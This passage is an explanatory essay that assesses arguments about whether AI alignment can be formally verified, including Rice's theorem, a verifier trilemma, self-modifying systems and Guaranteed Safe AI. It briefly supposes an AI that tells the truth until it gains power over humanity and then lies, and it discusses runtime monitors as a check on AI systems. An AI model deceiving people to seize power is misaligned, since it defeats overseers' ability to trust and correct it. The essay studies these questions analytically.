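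They could limit X to inputs that might really occur, which takes only a few inequalities for the aircraft networks. Nobody has a similar description of everything that users, websites and other programs might send to a chatbot. Writing one would require a model of the world, which the all-input guarantee was supposed to make unnecessary. Some researchers propose building such a model as part of an approach called Guaranteed Safe AI, which combines it with a safety specification and a verifier. Großmann points out that the resulting guarantees hold only if the specification and the world model are good enough.

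A guarantee for every environment can also make a model less useful. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, use the example of phishing emails, which trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email itself may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline, while the harm is in the web page or file, which is not given to the model. A model is therefore guaranteed never to write a phishing email only if it refuses to write any email. Similarly, a model that must never attack a real system would have to refuse every capture-the-flag exercise whose simulated network could look the same as a real one.

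Narayanan and Kapoor allow for exceptions, such as copyrighted text that a model has memorised, where the output is a problem whatever anyone does with it. A property that must hold on every input suits these cases better than others, because whether the output is bad doesn't depend on the setting. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to their essay, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it or in the way people use it.

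For the capture-the-flag tests, the simplest such measure was to cut the internet connection. If the machines had been offline, no output could have reached an outside organisation, whatever the weights were. Anthropic and Irregular assumed they were offline, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Any proof that the tests were harmless would have been invalid because it would have relied on the same assumption.

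## Do these theorems show that assurance is impossible?

Several writers have concluded from theorems like these that nobody can ever establish that an advanced AI system is safe. They usually speak of a system being "aligned", meaning that it behaves as people intend. The argument runs as follows:

1. Whether a system is aligned depends only on which outputs it gives for which inputs, and some systems are aligned while others aren't. Alignment is therefore a nontrivial semantic property.
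2. Advanced AI systems are Turing-complete.
3. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm decides a nontrivial semantic property for every program in a Turing-complete language.
4. So nobody can verify that an advanced AI system is aligned.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) gives the most sweeping version in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. He defines AGI as a system that is Turing-complete and can rewrite itself without restriction, and concludes that no such system can have a lasting certificate of safety. But he grants that checking one fixed, finite system is decidable. He also calls it an empirical question whether any particular deployed system ever fails in the way his theorems allow.

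Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, applies Rice's theorem only to Turing-complete architectures, and notes that deployed language models are not strictly Turing-complete. For those models, Agarwal relies on the NP-hardness of checking ReLU networks. Großmann cites Agarwal to support his own claim that alignment is "not solvable", but adds that these are worst-case results and don't imply that every restricted system is hard to verify. He still thinks the worst case is the right one to study, because a general guarantee has to hold in rare and difficult cases too.

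The first premise assumes an exact definition of aligned behaviour, which nobody has for a chatbot. The second is true of an agent with unlimited memory but false of the model inside it. Even if we accept both, the conclusion doesn't follow, because step 3 is about a method that works for every program and step 4 is about one system.

### From every program to one program

For any fixed set of true axioms, some safe programs can't be proved safe. Take a program to be safe if it never outputs 0, and suppose we could prove every safe program safe from those axioms. Given any program, a computer could then alternate between running it on more and more inputs and going through all possible proofs one by one. It would eventually find either an input that gives 0 or a proof that there is none. This would decide whether the program ever outputs 0, which Rice's theorem shows no computer can do for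 every program.

A developer who can't certify one of those programs can write a different one that she can certify. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) accepts the argument from Rice's theorem for arbitrary AI systems and concludes that developers should build systems from parts that already have proofs. If the parts have some property and the way of joining them preserves it, the whole system has it too. In one of the paper's examples, a network should output a probability but sometimes returns numbers above 1 or below 0. Adding a last step that clips the output to between 0 and 1 fixes this for every input, whatever the weights are.

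For agents that run in a loop, Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the system into a final state after a set number of steps. They write that once a system is sure to halt, its alignment becomes decidable as well, though this also requires a fixed limit on the inputs. They want the step limit to be practical and suggest about 2^80 steps, which would take two weeks on a machine that performs 10^18 steps a second.

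Gumbau Mezquita replies that finiteness does not avoid the problem, because a guarantee would have to cover every finite configuration that a self-modifying system might run on. He relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can decide which statements of first-order logic, a standard formal language, are true of every finite structure. This is because a finite table can record a program's computation, with one row for each step. The statement "this table is not a correct record of the program running until it stops" is true of every finite table exactly when the program never stops.

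The theorem is correct, but it only matters if there is no upper limit on the size of the hardware. With any limit, the number of configurations is finite and the question is decidable, though nobody could check them all. Even without a limit, we can prove particular statements, such as that the clipped output stays between 0 and 1 on a computer of any size, if the computer works correctly.

### Whatever training produces

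A defender of the impossibility argument can answer that AI developers don't write their programs. Training produces weights that nobody designed, so a company needs a method that works on whatever weights it gets. A proof about a different system, built by hand to make the proof possible, doesn't help a company that wants to release the system it trained.

This is a better argument, but it no longer follows from Rice's theorem, because trained networks are only a small class of programs and may be easier to check.

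The method also doesn't have to succeed on every network. If a sound verifier rejects one, the company can train another. If one in 100 trained networks got a certificate, the company would need about 100 attempts. Repeated attempts don't weaken the result, because the verifier is sound. Training 100 networks is practical for a small image classifier, but not for a language model that takes months to train.

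Another possibility is to replace the network. Max Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI* describes an automated method that extracted the algorithm learned by a network trained to add numbers and wrote it as Python code. The researchers translated the code into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and proved that it adds all numbers correctly. The proof is about the code, so the guarantee applies only if people run the code instead of the network. Tegmark calls this a toy example, and nobody has extracted a readable program that does what a large language model does.

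### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita extends the argument to systems that modify their own code. He considers a fixed rule that turns each version of a system into the next, and assumes that the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe. He uses Rice's theorem to prove that no algorithm can tell for every program whether the next modification leaves its safety unchanged. He concludes that a certificate can last only if the system's behaviour has stopped changing, and therefore that only "narrow" AI can be certified permanently.

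These theorems don't show that assurance is impossible, because some changing systems can be certified permanently even when the modification rule meets all the conditions of the theorem. Suppose a system counts as safe if it always gives an output and never outputs 0, and each modification adds 2 to every odd output and turns every even output into 0. A system that always outputs 2 is safe, but its next version isn't. A system that always outputs 1 becomes one that always outputs 3, then one that always outputs 5, and so on. Its behaviour keeps changing, but every version is safe because an odd number plus 2 is always odd.

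Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that the theorem no longer applies if developers allow only certain modifications, though the system may then improve itself less. He also argues that one AGI can't solve the problem by supervising another, because a supervisor capable of auditing an AGI would also have to be an AGI and would need its own supervisor.

But checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Designers could require a system to submit a proof with every modification, and a short program that never changes could check the proof. Gumbau Mezquita also discusses this design, which he calls "proof-carrying code". He identifies a drawback, which is that the system could not take some safe actions because their proofs would be too long.

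### Arguments from finite evidence

*AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion essay in Scientific American by the philosopher Marcus Arvan, argues without Rice's theorem that no research can establish that a system is aligned. Arvan's reason is that infinitely many rules fit any set of test results. For example, a system might follow the rule "tell humans the truth", or it might follow "tell humans the truth until I gain power over humanity" and lie after that. Both rules fit everything researchers can observe before the system gains power. Arvan does think people can achieve "adequately aligned" behaviour the way they do with one another, through incentives, policing and deterrence.

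Arvan's argument is sound for behavioural tests. A neuron with a secret key also passes nearly all of them. But he extends the argument to research on a network's internals, where it fails. Two systems that follow different rules must differ somewhere in their code or weights, even if they have behaved identically so far. The evidence is therefore there, though finding it may take more computation than anyone has.

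A proof can also cover every situation when the number of situations is very large. Arvan points out that chess offers more possibilities than there are atoms in the universe. We can still prove that a bishop on a white square will never reach a black one in any game, because bishops only move diagonally.

Agarwal makes the argument from finite evidence more precise as part of a trilemma. According to this result, no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable all at once, where "tractable" means that it finishes in time polynomial in the size of the system. Any two are possible together:

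| Method | Sound | Complete | Tractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every pattern of active neurons | yes | yes | no |
| Propagate intervals through the network | yes | no | yes |
| Always answer "aligned" | no | yes | yes |

For ReLU networks, the trilemma follows directly from NP-hardness if P and NP are different. Agarwal adds a statistical argument that is supposed to hold even if P equals NP. A fast verifier can examine only finitely many inputs, so some misaligned system always behaves like an aligned one on all of those inputs, and the verifier must certify both or reject both.

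Agarwal's example is a system with a single parameter θ. It takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is greater than θ, and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of inputs, which means θ is at most 0.05. A system with θ = 0.04 is aligned and one with θ = 0.06 isn't, but their outputs differ only when x is between those values. A tester who tries 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 gets the same outputs from both.

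However, a verifier that reads θ can compare it with 0.05. This one comparison gives the right answer for every system of this kind, so the verifier is sound, complete and tractable. Agarwal defines the verifier as a procedure that receives the system, but the proof assumes that the verifier uses only the system's outputs.

Even a tester could do nearly as well with a single query. If she submits 0.05 and gets 1, θ is below 0.05. If she gets 0, θ is 0.05 or more, so only a system with θ exactly 0.05 remains in doubt. Agarwal proves that a tester with n queries must wrongly reject some aligned systems, but sets the boundary between aligned and misaligned after the tester has chosen her queries, whereas a real tester knows the specification in advance.

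The statistical argument is therefore a limit on testing. If P equalled NP, a fast algorithm could read a ReLU network's weights and solve the reachability problem exactly, and the trilemma would fail for these networks. Gumbau Mezquita's proof that every "faithful" verifier with limited resources can be fooled is also about testing, because his verifiers base their verdict on a finite number of observed outputs and never read the code.

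Agarwal also tested the trilemma on a trained network with two inputs and 32 hidden neurons. The property to verify was that the output is at least 0.5 whenever both inputs are between 0.5 and 1. Interval propagation certified boxes covering up to 49% of this square, but not boxes covering 64% or more. It failed on the larger boxes because it treats neurons separately, which makes its bounds loose. Agarwal presents this failure as the gap that the statistical argument predicts, but that argument is about testing, and interval propagation computes bounds from the weights without running any tests. With only two inputs, 32 neurons have at most 529 patterns of activity, so solving at most 529 linear programs would show whether the property holds on the whole square.

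The half of the trilemma that rests on NP-hardness still holds, but only for the worst case. Agarwal sensibly concludes from it that anyone who makes a safety claim should state which of the three properties they have given up, what the guarantee covers and what it leaves out.

### Is running a system the only way to predict it?

A system is computationally irreducible if no simplified model can predict its future faster than the system itself reaches it. Astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be in a million years without following it through every orbit, but ecologists often have no such shortcut for a forest or a lake. *The limited upside of interpretability*, an essay from 2022, argues that advanced AI systems will plausibly be irreducible too. If so, running a system in an environment is the most efficient way to find out what it will do there, and studying its internals won't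 provide a shortcut. The essay compares the hope for such a shortcut with the Human Brain Project, which spent years and $1.6 billion, by the essay's account, without producing a model that predicts how a brain behaves.

The essay does allow that rough predictions are possible. Physicists can calculate the pressure of a gas without following each molecule, and similarly simple models may work for AI, though they would answer only a limited range of questions.

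Most of the replies took up this point. One commenter, Erik, wrote that nobody can predict the moves of the chess program AlphaZero without running it, but anyone who roughly knows how it works can predict that it will win. Another, Beth, objected that the argument would also rule out predicting people, which we do quite well from their goals and habits. The essay's author agreed that people can be predicted this way, but answered that it is hard to find someone's intentions by looking at their brain. Beren, who has worked in neuroscience, replied that networks are far easier to study than brains, since researchers can read every weight exactly and repeat an experiment on identical copies.

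The main argument is that a model of a network's internals is sure to hold only in environments where someone has tested it. One example is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all update by the same simple rule. Changing one cell at the start can change the whole later pattern.

But this example shows that proving a bound can be much easier than making an exact prediction. If each cell's next state depends only on itself and its two neighbours, a change to one cell can spread by at most one cell per step in each direction. After 1,000 steps, it cannot have affected any cell more than 1,000 places away. We can prove this for every rule of this kind and every starting row, without running the automaton.

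Safety questions are usually about bounds on a model's behaviour. A company needs to know that its model won't write something in B, but it doesn't need to predict exactly what the model will write. Running the model on one known input takes little compute, but it can't replace a proof that a property holds for every input. The irreducibility of future AI systems is also a conjecture, whereas NP-hardness is a theorem. The essay's pessimism may still be right for a property like "never deceives anyone", if no simple fact about the network is enough to establish it.

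### Guarantees that reject some safe systems

Faced with Agarwal's trilemma, engineers often give up completeness and accept that they will reject some safe systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this approach to advanced AI. It argues that tests are not enough for systems that could do great harm, and points out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. It also notes that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a better theory of engineering later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

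Under the Guaranteed Safe AI plan, the verifier can produce a proof that the system always meets its specification within a mathematical model of the world, or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. If neither is available, the plan allows an estimate of that limit that becomes reliable with more computing time.

The world model can allow for more than could really happen, instead of predicting exactly what will. This is called a sound over-approximation. Suppose a delivery robot needs one second to stop and travels 2 metres in that time. Its designers assume that pedestrians can move in any direction at up to 3 metres per second. If the robot brakes whenever someone comes within 5 metres, it will always stop before they can meet. Because the method is incomplete, the robot will also brake for many people who would never have crossed its path. The guarantee fails if somebody runs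 at 6 metres per second, because the world model is then false.

Critics doubt that anyone can build such models for the harms that matter most. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, nobody could measure the state of the world accurately enough to derive strong guarantees. Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes a similar point about biology, arguing that some proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. A proponent who replied to Dickson agreed with most of his specific points, but expected AI systems to become much better at mathematics and attackers to become much more powerful, which would make formal proof both easier and more necessary.

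*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the plan, names Dickson's and Hatfield-Dodds's criticisms as the two most substantive. A commenter on it asked how anyone could build a sound over-approximation of human psychology, meaning a model that includes every reaction people could actually have. For the robot, the model only needed a limit on how fast people can move. Nobody knows a similar limit on how people might react to a text. If the model allows every conceivable reaction, any sentence might lead to harm, and the verifier will certify only a system that outputs no text.

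Another critic of the same defence called it "risible" to claim that useful over-approximations are feasible. The critic supported monitoring AI systems while they run, but thought monitoring would be pointless if there were a real guarantee. That objection is weaker, because a guarantee depends on its world model and a monitor can detect when that model is wrong. For example, the robot's designers could have it stop as soon as its sensors detect anyone moving faster than 3 metres per second.

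Both sides see more promise in software, where people write the rules themselves and can state them exactly. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write formally verified programs, but not as a replacement for work on the safety of general AI systems, partly because a company that built only verified tools could not compete with one that built general AI.

Tegmark proposes changing that competition by law, banning AGI without quantitative safety bounds just as the United States bans the sale of drugs without them. An uncertified system could then no longer displace a certified one in the market covered by the ban, but the ban would also apply to any safe system that nobody has managed to certify.
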